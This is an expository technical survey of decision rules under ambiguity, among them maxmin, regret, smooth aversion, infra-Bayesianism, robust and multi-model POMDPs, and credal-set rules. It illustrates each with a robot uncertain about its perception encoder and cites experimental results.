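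| Plan | Average | Lowest value | Smooth value (square root) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 7 | 0 | 4.90 | 5 |
| Plank | 5.1 | 3 | 4.99 | 4 |
| Detour | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture of the best and worst cases in 1951. The agent picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each plan as α times its highest value plus (1 − α) times its lowest. In example A, each plan's score equals its average value when "shadow" has probability α, so the choice again switches from Detour to Cross at α = 0.5.

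Example B shows how this rule differs from averaging. With α = 0.7, trusting the sensor and reading it backwards both score 6, more than the 5 for always detouring. In effect, the robot assumes that the sensor is probably faithful when it scores the first plan and probably inverted when it scores the second. It also scores a coin toss between the two plans at only 5, which violates uncertainty aversion.

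Ellsberg's own rule mixes the worst case with a best estimate. If the robot estimates the probability of "shadow" at 0.7 and has confidence ρ in that estimate, Cross scores 7ρ and Detour still scores 5. The robot crosses if ρ is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

The smooth rule comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. The agent gives each encoder a probability, as in averaging, but passes each plan's value through an increasing function φ before it takes the average:

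V(π) = Σ q_i φ(V_i(π))

If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as values rise, the agent dislikes plans whose value varies between encoders. If φ is the square root, Cross scores 0.7 × √10 + 0.3 × √0, or about 2.21. Squaring this gives 4.90, the sure value that the agent would consider equally good. Detour beats Cross by 0.1 and Plank by 0.01 on this measure.

That result depends on where zero is on the utility scale. If we add 100 to every entry in example A, Cross is worth 106.95 and Detour 105, so the robot crosses. Klibanoff and colleagues derive a form of φ that avoids this problem, φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity. Cross is then worth 5.84 at α = 0.1, 4.65 at α = 0.2 and 1.20 at α = 1. As α grows, the value of Cross approaches its worst case, 0, and in the limit of infinite α the rule becomes maxmin.

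Smooth aversion needs probabilities over the encoders, so the objections to the prior apply to it too. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives newer axioms for smooth aversion and studies the special case in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true model. In example B, sensor readings alone can't reveal it.

A plan's regret is the gap between its score and the best plan's score under the same encoder. Minimax regret, which Savage proposed, chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In example A, the best scores are 10 for a shadow and 5 for a hole, so the regrets are 0 and 5 for Cross, 4 and 2 for Plank, 5 and 0 for Detour, and 6 and 1 for Wait. Plank is chosen because its largest regret is only 4, even though it never ranks first under averaging.

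Plank no longer wins once the robot can randomize. Crossing with probability 0.3 and detouring otherwise beats Plank under both encoders and lowers the largest regret to 3.5. Crossing or detouring with equal probability lowers it further, to 2.5, but the worst-case value is then only 2.5, half of Detour's.

Minimax regret also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the robot could cross with a second parcel, for a score of 14 over a shadow and −10 over a hole. The best score for a shadow is now 14, which raises Plank's largest regret to 8 and Detour's to 9. Cross's is only 5, so adding a plan that the robot would not choose makes it switch from Plank to Cross. Maxmin avoids this because a plan's worst score doesn't depend on the other plans.

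### Worst cases for an agent smaller than its world

The rules so far take a set of candidate encoders as given, and maxmin's guarantee requires the correct encoder to be in it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel argue that an agent in the real world can't expect to list a complete and correct model of its environment, and that this is a reason to use maxmin. Their theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, addresses misspecification, which learning theorists call *non-realizability*. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) introduces the problem. In an interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), Kosoy described the theory as a way to handle non-realizability in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its actions.

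*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) argues that an agent can't compute an exact model of the world. The world contains the agent and may contain more complex agents, so an exact model would take more computation than the agent has. But the agent may still learn a property of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0" for a stream of bits. A hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions with that property. The agent scores a plan by its lowest expected utility over the set, as if an adversary, whom the post calls Murphy, had picked the distribution. If the world has the property, the plan's expected utility is at least that score.

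For encoders, such a hypothesis might be "patches wider than a metre are shadows", with no claim about narrower ones. The set contains every encoder that fits this description, so it can include the correct encoder even if the agent could never write that encoder down.

A critic can accept all this and still assign probabilities to the members of the set. Infra-Bayesians answer that those probabilities would be another complete model of the world, probably a wrong one. That is a good reason to distrust the extra probabilities, but it doesn't prove that the minimum should replace them, since a Hurwicz mixture also needs no probabilities. The argument for the minimum is its guarantee, which a rule that gives weight to the best case doesn't provide.

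Infra-Bayesian agents can also put ordinary probabilities on whole hypotheses. They find a plan's minimum value within each hypothesis, then average these values using the probabilities. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to "the patch is a shadow" and 0.4 to a hypothesis that allows either encoder. Cross is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is more than Detour's 5. When an observation rules out some futures, the agent keeps a record of the utility it expected in them so that its later choices agree with its original plan.

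Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that agents can learn with such hypotheses. In each round the agent acts, receives an observation and calculates its reward. A model gives a set of possible distributions over observations for each action. The actual distribution may be any member of the set, may change every round and may depend on everything that has happened. Regret here is the total reward that the maxmin action guarantees under the model, minus the agent's expected total reward.

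For tasks that come in episodes, Appel and Kosoy obtain a bound of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here H is the episode length, and S, A and T are the numbers of states, actions and episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For robust linear bandits, they reduce the dependence on the dimension Z of the model class from Z² to Z. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can match its √T growth.

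The agent in this theory doesn't stay pessimistic in a favorable environment. Suppose the models "this action yields a reward of at least 0.5" and "this action yields a reward of at least 0.7" are both true. An algorithm with low regret against both will average about 0.7 or more. However, the regret bounds require that the agent can calculate its reward from its action and observation, so they don't cover an agent whose utility depends on a state it can't observe.

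### Tests of an infra-Bayesian agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on small problems, mostly *bandits*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options (arms) with uncertain payoffs. As a check, they gave their agent a single ordinary prior on four two-armed bandits, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

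In one test, arm 1 gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picked new probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4, while arm 1 guarantees 0.3. At worst, arm 2 averages 0.4 when arm 1 would have averaged 0.7, so the agent gets 0.3 less per step than it could have. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can get 0.5 less, because arm 1 may average 0.3 when arm 2 would have averaged 0.8.

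Each Bayesian agent in this test puts all its probability on one corner of the allowed range, and some corners favour arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. The test therefore shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, but it doesn't show that a sensible prior does worse.

In another test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm was also a trap, with a small chance of giving a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was better but not to whether the world was risky. The table compares this agent with a Bayesian agent that always pulled the arm with the highest expected reward.

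| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Bayesian's prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with an accurate prior in risky worlds, and its median regret was 99 times as high in mostly safe ones. In a world that was almost certainly dangerous, it did far better than a Bayesian that was almost certain the world was safe. Thompson sampling, a method that explores by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses, barely helped that Bayesian, whose median regret was still 595.2.

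The regret figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull over 100 pulls. With those numbers, a Bayesian agent that gives "risky" a probability of *x* expects 0.7 − 10*x* from the better arm and 0.3 from the other. Once it knows which arm is which, it avoids the trap whenever *x* is above 0.04, so a prior of 5% would have made it cautious. The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage depends on comparing it with a Bayesian agent whose prior is very confident and wrong.

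Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. But it knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this experiment doesn't test worst-case reasoning about unknown models.

### Objections to the worst case

Critics often complain that maxmin ignores how likely each encoder is. In example A, the robot takes the detour even if the evidence for "shadow" is overwhelming, as long as "hole" stays in the set. Defenders can reply that such evidence belongs in the credal set. If the robot is sure that the probability of "shadow" lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the minimum for Cross is 6, and the robot crosses. It needs only a lower bound on the probability, not an exact figure. But here it acts just as it would if it averaged with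 a probability of 0.6, so critics can ask where the 0.6 came from.

An agent that uses maxmin can also turn down a sure gain. Suppose the probability of "shadow" lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet wins 11 if the patch is a shadow and loses 10 if it is a hole, and a second bet does the reverse. Each has a worst expected value of 0.4 × 11 − 0.6 × 10 = −1.6, so a robot that considers them one at a time refuses both, even though together they pay 1 for certain. A robot that averages would accept at least one of them, whatever probability it gives to "shadow". The maxmin agent can avoid the problem by ranking complete plans, because accepting both bets has a worst expected value of 1, but it can only do this if it knows that the second bet is coming.

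The more serious problem is that the choice depends on the extremes of the set. Suppose someone adds a third encoder, which classifies the patch as a shadow and a glint beside it as ice on the detour. If Cross, Plank, Detour and Wait are worth 10, 6, 1 and 4 under this encoder, their worst-case values become 0, 3, 1 and 4, so the robot now waits. The new encoder would have this effect even if it were implausible or had been planted. Some assumptions can also enlarge the set. Rectangularity, for example, lets the worst case vary separately at each step of a long plan. Even an observation can widen the range of probabilities, an effect called dilation.

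An extreme encoder can also make plans tie under maxmin. Suppose one candidate encoder represents the scene as "the parcel is already lost", and every plan scores 0 under it. Every plan's worst-case score is then 0 or lower, and in example A all four plans tie. Minimax regret handles this case better, because every plan has a regret of 0 under that encoder and the choice depends on the regrets under the other encoders. A maxmin agent could break the tie by comparing the next-lowest scores, which would lead it to choose Detour again.

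Klibanoff and colleagues object that a credal set mixes up what an agent knows with how cautious it is. If one agent uses a larger set than another, it may have less information, or it may have the same information and dislike ambiguity more. An engineer could make the set reflect only information, for example by including every sensor model that past tests haven't ruled out. The agent's caution is then fixed at the maximum, because it considers only the worst case in that set.

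An agent can at least check how much its choice depends on where the edges are set. Suppose the robot's best estimate for "shadow" is 0.7, and it considers every probability within a margin *m* of that estimate. The minimum for Cross is 10 × (0.7 − *m*), so the robot crosses if *m* is below 0.2 and detours if it is above. Two engineers who favour margins of 0.05 and 0.15 don't need to agree, because the robot crosses either way.

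## Planning many steps ahead against the worst encoder

Maxmin is easy to apply to example A, which has four plans and two encoders, but over many steps the table of plans becomes far too large. If a robot has two actions and two possible observations, a five-step plan must specify an action for each of 31 situations (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), so there are 2^31 deterministic plans, more than two billion.

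The planner must also assume either that the worst encoder stays the same for the whole plan or that it can change from step to step. The first assumption fits a badly trained encoder that keeps making the same mistakes, while the second fits a camera in changing light, where the errors may differ from one image to the next. The same plan can have different worst-case values under these two assumptions, and they require different planning algorithms.

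### Robust MDPs

Researchers first solved the many-step problem for agents that see the state but are unsure how it changes. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a POMDP whose state the agent can observe. In a *robust MDP*, each state *s* and action *a* has a set U(s, a) of possible probability distributions over the next state, instead of one known distribution. Garud Iyengar published a theory of robust MDPs in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. The central formula is the robust Bellman equation:

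V(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ min_p Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the highest value the agent can guarantee from state *s*, the minimum runs over the distributions *p* in U(s, a), and the sum runs over next states. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count less. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for an MDP.

Suppose a robot at the foot of a ramp can take a slow path worth 6 or try the ramp. Each attempt reaches the top, which is worth 10, with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Otherwise the robot rolls back to the foot and can try again. The top is better than the foot, so the worst probability is 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the value *x* of trying until it succeeds satisfies x = 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4x), which gives about 8.4. This is more than 6, so the robot tries the ramp.

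For larger problems, a planner can start with any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side to get a better guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

The equation relies on *rectangularity*, the assumption that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. The planner then needs only a small minimization for each pair. This assumption fails if, for example, the robot faces two ramps at an unknown temperature, and cold weather makes one ramp harder and the other easier. No single temperature is the worst for both ramps. The equation would still use the worst case for each, so it could return a value that is too low.

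In a rectangular robust MDP, it makes no difference whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed or can change at every step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) attributes this result to Iyengar and explains that an agent that sees the state has a best plan that needs no memory, so it acts the same way each time it returns to a state. An adversary that chooses the probabilities gains nothing by changing its choice, because it faces the same problem each time. On the ramp, 0.6 is the worst probability for every attempt.

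### Why one unknown encoder breaks rectangularity

A list of candidate encoders isn't a rectangular set, because each candidate fixes the readings for every state together. In example B, the sensor is either faithful or inverted. If an adversary could choose the worst reading separately for holes and shadows, the list would grow from two sensors to four. It would include one that always prints "hole" and one that always prints "shadow", even if the robot knows that neither is possible. With *k* candidates and *n* states, there can be up to kⁿ combinations.

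Separate choices at each step make an even bigger difference. Suppose the robot meets ten patches and can prod any of them with a stick before it acts. Each prod deducts 3 points and shows whether the patch is a hole. As in example B, a robot that can tell holes from shadows averages 7.5 points per patch, so it averages 7.5 − 3 = 4.5 on a patch it prods. Comparing the result with the sensor's reading also shows whether the sensor was faithful on that patch.

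| Plan for ten patches | Worst total if the sensor type is fixed | Worst total if it can switch |
|---|---|---|
| Always detour | 50 | 50 |
| Prod every patch | 45 | 45 |
| Prod the first patch, then use the sensor accordingly | 72 | 27 |

If the sensor type is fixed, one prod is enough to make the sensor useful. The first patch is worth 4.5 and the other nine are worth 7.5 each. If the type can switch, the adversary can invert whatever the robot has just learned, and those nine patches are worth only 2.5 each.

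No plan can guarantee more than 50 points against a switching sensor. If a fair coin decides the sensor type before each patch, the readings carry no information, and no action earns more than 5 points on average. A planner that assumes switching therefore has no reason to give up points to learn about the encoder. If the encoder is in fact fixed, this robot loses 22 points by assuming that it switches.

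### Fixed and switching encoders as different games

Bovy and colleagues treat each assumption as a game between the agent and an opponent they call nature, which chooses the probabilities. Under *full stickiness*, nature makes one choice that holds throughout, while under *zero stickiness* it can choose again at every step. In their delivery drone example, a dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, whereas the effect of the wind changes over time. In an intermediate case, a city might move its drone monitors before settling on final positions, so the probability of detection becomes fixed only later.

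When the agent can't see the state, the two games can have different values even if the set is rectangular. In a small example by Bovy and colleagues, the agent can guarantee 66⅔ if nature's choice is fixed but only 65½ if nature can switch. The agent has to remember what it has observed, and it may act differently on two visits to the same state. Nature can therefore gain by adapting its choice to earlier observations.

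The order of moves can matter more. In another of their examples, the agent can guarantee 150 if nature must commit before the agent acts, but only 30 if nature sees the action first. A badly trained encoder corresponds to nature moving first with a fixed choice, because the encoder was already wrong when the robot set out. Nature moves second when someone watches the robot and adjusts the sensor in response.

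Published methods don't always match the problem they are meant to solve. Of the six robust POMDP papers that Bovy and colleagues classify, four use methods that assume the model can change between steps, and two use methods that assume it stays fixed. One of the four, by Soroush Saghafian (2018), describes one unknown, fixed model, but its algorithm allows the model to change at every step. Such a method could produce a more cautious plan than the stated problem requires.

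Bovy and colleagues also prove that a best guaranteed value exists in all these games when the number of steps is finite. They leave the question open for discounted problems with infinitely many steps.

### Planning against a list of models

Multi-environment POMDPs, the finite lists of models that Bovy and colleagues studied in 2025, keep the unknown model fixed. Each model *i* can have its own transition function, observation function, reward function and starting belief. The agent looks for the plan π with the highest

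min_i V_i(π)

where V_i(π) is the plan's value under model *i*. This is maxmin applied to complete plans. A plan can include steps that test which model is correct, as prodding does.

The researchers convert the list into one larger POMDP whose states include the index of the correct model, as in averaging. But an adversary, rather than the agent, chooses the probabilities of the indices and picks the ones that are worst for the agent's plan, so the researchers call the result an *adversarial-belief POMDP*.

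The worst belief puts all its probability on one model, as it does when the credal set contains every distribution, so each plan has the same worst-case value as in the original list.

Bovy and colleagues also show how to convert any such list into one whose models differ only in their observation and reward functions. They first rewrite the list so that only the transition functions differ. Each state of the new problem then contains one copy of the world for every model, and each copy changes according to its own model's transition function. The correct model determines which copy produces the agent's observations and rewards, so uncertainty about how the world changes becomes uncertainty about which copy the agent is observing. The conversion can make the problem much larger, since three models with 10 states each need 1,000 combined states.

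The reward functions also have to differ, at least when the number of steps is finite. The proof uses a one-step problem with two actions and only one possible observation. Under model 1, the first action has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of −1, and under model 2 the rewards are reversed. The only optimal plan is to choose between the actions with a fair coin. The observation functions can't differ because there is only one possible observation, and if the models also shared a reward function, some plan that isn't random would be optimal too. An agent that has one utility function over states and doubts only its encoder therefore faces a narrower problem than the general one.

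### Why randomizing helps

In the two-action problem, either action alone can score −1, while a coin toss between them guarantees an expected score of 0. The toss works because no model gives both actions a bad score.

The same can happen with encoders. Suppose a robot sees a dark patch on each of two paths and knows that exactly one patch is a hole. Encoder 1 places the hole on the right path and encoder 2 places it on the left. The scores in this example are invented.

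| Plan | Value under encoder 1 | Value under encoder 2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left path | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Right path | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Left with probability 1/3, otherwise right | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 |

A robot that can't randomize takes the right path and guarantees 3. The lottery guarantees 4.67.

Bovy and colleagues find the best lottery with a pair of *linear programs*, which are optimization problems whose goals and constraints are all weighted sums. The agent's program chooses a probability y_π for each plan and makes the guarantee *v* as large as possible:

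maximize v, subject to Σ y_π V_i(π) ≥ v for every model i

The adversary's program chooses a probability q_i for each model and makes the agent's best achievable value as small as possible:

minimize v, subject to Σ q_i V_i(π) ≤ v for every plan π

In both programs, the probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one. A standard theorem about linear programs implies that both have the same optimal *v*. In the path example, the adversary gives encoder 1 a probability of 4/9, which makes both paths worth 4.67. No lottery can do better against that mixture, so 4.67 is the highest value that any lottery can guarantee.

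The adversary's solution also connects maxmin to averaging. An agent that averages with a probability of 4/9 for encoder 1 ranks the lottery among its best plans. It ranks either path just as high, so averaging gives it no reason to randomize. Maxmin does give it a reason, but the guarantee falls back to 3 if the adversary sees the lottery's outcome before picking the encoder.

For plans with many steps, the values in these programs come from *α-vectors*. An α-vector lists the value of one plan from every possible starting state, so in the larger POMDP it covers every model. A planner can discard an α-vector if another has values at least as high for every starting state.

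Long problems still have too many α-vectors to list, so AB-HSVI extends HSVI (heuristic search value iteration), a standard method that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable value. AB-HSVI uses the adversary's program to find the worst starting belief for the plans found so far, searches for better plans from that belief, then solves the program again. It stops when the two bounds at the worst belief are close enough. The agent's program then gives the final lottery. The agent can draw one complete plan at the start, or get the same value by randomizing at each step with probabilities that depend on its history.

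### Tests on birds and rocks

Bovy and colleagues created their own benchmarks because none existed for lists of POMDPs. In the bird problem, a conservation agency tries to raise the population of an endangered species but can only observe whether the population looks high or low. In the example that introduces the problem, the experts disagree about how well controlling feral cats works and about the observation function. One believes that observers mistake a middling population for a low one 50% of the time, and another says 40%.

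The researchers generated the experts' models at random, ran three versions of each of seven problem sizes, and gave AB-HSVI one hour per problem. The algorithm converged for five sizes when the experts disagreed only about observations, for two when they disagreed only about transitions, and for one when they disagreed about both. Disagreement about observations was therefore usually easier to plan for than disagreement about transitions, but on the smallest problem the algorithm took 85 seconds when the experts disagreed only about observations and 59 seconds when they disagreed only about transitions.

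The RockSample tests measured how much value a robust plan gives up. A rover earns 10 for each good rock it samples and loses 10 for each bad one. It knows how many rocks are good but not which ones, and each model on the list corresponds to one possible set of good rocks. The table shows four of the problems, and its last column gives the rover's lowest value when it follows the best plan for one model but another is correct.

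| Grid | Models | Seconds to solve all models separately | Seconds for the robust plan | Ratio | Guaranteed value of the robust plan | Lowest value with the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 2 | 20 | 42 | 2.1 | 15.6 | −1.4 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 44 | 775 | 17.7 | 14.2 | −0.9 |
| 3 × 3 | 4 | 44 | 2,841 | 65.1 | 14.4 | −1.4 |
| 6 × 6 | 2 | 403 | 1,008 | 2.5 | 14.1 | −2.0 |

The robust plan lost little in the problem with four models. It guaranteed a score of 14.4, while a rover that knew which model was correct would have scored between 17.2 and 18.1. But the computing time rose steeply with the number of models. Across the seven problems in this comparison, computing the robust plan took between 2 and 65 times as long as solving all the separate models together. The time also depended on where the rocks were. On a 4 × 4 grid with two rocks, moving them from beside the rover to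 far corners raised the time from 131 to 1,589 seconds.

These results don't transfer easily to encoders learned from data. The largest test problem had 101 states, and no list had more than six models. The bird problem has two possible observations and RockSample has three, while a camera can produce an enormous number of images. Every observation function was an explicit table of probabilities, which an image classifier doesn't supply. The correct model was also on the list by design, so the tests don't measure how a robust plan performs when several learned encoders share the same mistake.

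RockSample is also a weak test of doubt about encoders, because its models differ on a fact about the world, namely which rocks are good. Bovy and colleagues show that the same problem can be written with a single observation function and an adversary that chooses the starting state. Only the bird problem has experts who disagree about what an observation means.

### How far can the sensor drift?

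An engineer often has a plan and a sensor specification but no list of alternative encoders. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) start from the plan and ask how wrong the observation function can be before the plan's value falls below a chosen threshold.

Let O₀ be the observation function the engineer assumed. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the candidate set contains every observation function whose probabilities all lie within δ of those in O₀. Readings that are impossible under O₀ stay impossible. The task is to find the largest δ for which the plan's worst loss over this set is still acceptable.

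Increasing δ only adds candidates, so the worst loss can never shrink, and the algorithm can find the largest acceptable δ by *bisection search*. It first tests δ = 1 and stops if the loss is acceptable. Otherwise it tests 0.5. If the loss there is acceptable, the answer lies between 0.5 and 1; if not, it lies between 0 and 0.5. Each further test halves the remaining range, so about 24 tests locate the answer to within one ten-millionth.

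Each test has to find the plan's worst value for a given δ, and here the difference between fixed and switching encoders reappears. Kraske and colleagues represent a plan as a *finite-state controller*, a machine with a limited number of memory nodes. Each node specifies an action, and the next observation determines the next node. If the observation function can switch, the adversary can choose its probabilities separately at every node. The worst value V(s, n) from state *s* and node *n* then satisfies

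V(s, n) = R(s, a) + γ min_O Σ T(s, a, s′) Σ O(s′, a, o) V(s′, n′)

where *a* is the action at node *n*, and *n′* is the node that follows observation *o*. The outer sum runs over next states and the inner one over observations. This is a robust Bellman equation without a choice of action, since the plan is already given. Its solution takes polynomial time, meaning that the cost grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

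If the observation function is fixed, the adversary has to use the same probabilities at every node that takes the same action, so the minimization no longer splits into separate parts. Kraske and colleagues show that their algorithm for this case can't run in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Its running time is at most exponential in the number of unknown probabilities.

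For one version of the two-door Tiger problem, the switching calculation took 0.006 seconds and the fixed one took 277 seconds. On the next larger version, the fixed calculation ran out of memory. The switching algorithm also handled a RockSample problem with 1.5 million combined states in about half an hour.

A switching adversary can do everything a fixed one can, so a plan tolerates at least as much fixed error as switching error. The switching tolerance is therefore a safe substitute for the fixed one. In the three Tiger problems that both algorithms solved, the two tolerances agreed to four decimal places.

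The two tolerances differ in a case study where a rover can cross a sandy corridor or take a longer route around it. Crossing earns 1, and the longer route earns 0.9. The rover can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular, but otherwise it gets stuck. It measures the grains' size, then their texture, and each reading is correct 99% of the time. If the engineer accepts a 10% loss of value, the tolerance is 0.1078 for a fixed error and 0.1006 for a switching one. Against a fixed error, the plan therefore keeps at least 90% of its value as long as both sensors are right at least 88.2% of the time.

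The gap arises because two mistakes can cancel. Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover should go around. If it measures the size correctly, a false "smooth" reading sends it into the sand. If it has already mistaken the grains for small ones, a second mistake about texture still leads it around the sand, because it then believes the sand is small and smooth. A fixed adversary must use one error rate for texture in both situations. With δ = 0.1, it chooses 11%, and the plan's worst value is 0.8521. A switching adversary uses 11% after a correct size reading and 1% after a wrong one, which lowers the value to 0.8466.

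The gap here is much smaller than in the ten-patch example, where assuming a switching encoder instead of a fixed one lowered the guarantee from 72 to 50. The rover follows a given plan that never checks its sensors, while the robot with the stick can choose one that does. A small gap for a given plan therefore doesn't show that the assumption matters little when an agent is still choosing a plan.

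The switching error a plan can tolerate varies widely between tasks. With an acceptable loss of 5%, a near-optimal plan for Tiger tolerates an error of only 0.0031, while one for RockSample on a 5 × 5 grid tolerates 0.1413. The RockSample plan loses at most about 35% of its value however bad the readings are, so it tolerates any error if the engineer accepts a 45% loss.

An engineer can also use the tolerance to rank plans. Kraske and colleagues compared two plans for inspecting factory parts, one designed for a 99% accurate machine and the other for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Each plan accepts about 1 in 100 faulty parts when used with the machine it was designed for. The plan for the less accurate machine tolerated more measurement error over most of the range they tested. Ranking plans this way requires a threshold, but no probabilities over encoders or list of candidates. A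 different threshold can change the order.

A candidate set defined by distance also treats errors of the same size alike, whether or not they are plausible. An inverted version of the rover's 99% accurate sensor is right 1% of the time, so it lies at a distance of 0.98 from the original. A crossed wire could produce that sensor, but a set large enough to include it also includes nearly every other possible sensor. An engineer who suspects a crossed wire would do better to list the inverted sensor as a candidate and compute the plan's value under it directly.

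## Leaving some plans unranked

Averaging and maxmin both rank every pair of plans, even when the agent has almost no evidence about which encoder is correct. To make up for the missing evidence, averaging uses a prior and maxmin the worst case. Other rules rank a pair of plans only when the agent's evidence is enough to determine the order.

### The case against a complete ranking

In an example from Elga (2010), *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. On one view, which Elga argues against, this evidence supports no exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who wrote that in such cases "making a numerically determinate judgment would be unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley held that an agent with little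 evidence should have indeterminate beliefs, and that lack of information is the main reason to use imprecise probabilities.

A robot that has just arrived in a new city can be in the same position. Suppose the share of dark patches that were shadows ranged from 30% to 80% across the cities where it has worked before, and it can't tell which of those cities the new one resembles. Its credal set then contains every probability from 0.3 to 0.8 for encoder 1 (shadow).

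In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), the economist Truman Bewley starts from a version of Savage's axioms and drops completeness, the requirement to rank every pair of plans. He keeps the standard independence axiom, which maxmin weakens. He proves that the agent then has a closed, convex credal set and prefers one plan to another exactly when the first has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

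Bewley sees no reason why rationality should require completeness when probabilities are unknown. In his view, a rational agent pursues its own aims as well as it can with the information it has. If that information doesn't determine which of two plans serves those aims better, the agent makes no mistake by leaving them unranked.

Bewley also points out that people often disagree about joint decisions without wanting to bet on them. Suppose two engineers have the same data and aims, but one wants the robot to cross and the other wants it to detour. If each has a single probability for "shadow", one probability is above 0.5 and the other below, so both would gladly bet at some odds. If both instead have a range from 0.3 to 0.8, they can favour different plans and still refuse the bet. This is evidence about people, and mutual suspicion could also explain their reluctance to bet, though Bewley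 doubts that.

Defenders of averaging reply that a robot that crosses acts as if "shadow" had a probability of at least 0.5. Bewley answers that preferences explain only some of an agent's choices, so crossing need not show that the robot ranks Cross above Detour. The robot isn't indifferent between them either. If it were, raising the value of Detour from 5 to 5.1 would make it prefer Detour. If the probability of "shadow" ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, Cross is worth between 3 and 8, and the two plans stay unranked for any value of Detour between those limits.

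### Four rules for a credal set

Let V_q(π) be the average value of plan π when the encoders have the probabilities in *q*, and let C be the credal set.

The *unanimity rule* ranks π above ρ if V_q(π) is at least as high as V_q(ρ) for every *q* in C, and strictly higher for at least one. Bewley's version requires a strictly higher value for every *q*.

*Interval dominance* compares only the ranges of the two plans' values over C. It ranks π above ρ if the lowest value of π is higher than the highest value of ρ.

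*Maximality* permits a plan if no single alternative has a higher value for every *q* in C.

*E-admissibility* permits a plan if some *q* in C makes it at least as good as every alternative.

A plan is maximal if, for each alternative, there is some probability at which the plan does at least as well. That probability can differ from one alternative to the next, whereas an E-admissible plan must do at least as well as every alternative at a single probability.

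Here are the results for example A, with a probability of "shadow" between 0.3 and 0.8.

| Plan | Lowest value | Highest value | Survives interval dominance | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plank | 3.9 | 5.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detour | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | No | No | No |

All three tests exclude Wait, because Detour is one point better at every probability. The unanimity rule ranks only this pair. Plank is better than Cross when the probability is below 3/7 and better than Detour when it is above 2/3, so neither beats Plank across the whole range. But no probability meets both conditions, so Plank is never the best plan. Cross is best at 0.5 and above, and Detour is best at 0.5 and below.

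Troffaes proves that every E-admissible plan is maximal and that every maximal plan survives interval dominance. The maxmin choice is always maximal, but it need not be E-admissible, as the sure payoff of 2.35 in his coin example showed.

Interval dominance keeps more plans than maximality because it compares the plans' ranges of values, not their values at the same probability. Suppose the robot could also cross at speed, for a score of 10.2 over a shadow and −2 over a hole. This plan's value ranges from 1.66 to 7.76. No other plan has a lowest value above 7.76, so interval dominance keeps it. But Cross's value is at least 0.24 points higher at every probability from 0.3 to 0.8, so crossing at speed isn't maximal.

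Interval dominance takes little computation. Finding a plan's lowest or highest value takes one small linear program, so 100 plans take 200 programs. Maximality takes 9,900, one for each ordered pair of plans, and E-admissibility takes 100 larger ones. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter, since it never removes a plan that the stricter tests would keep. It is less useful for long plans, because a planner that relies on it can't use dynamic programming, the standard method of solving a problem backwards one step at a time.

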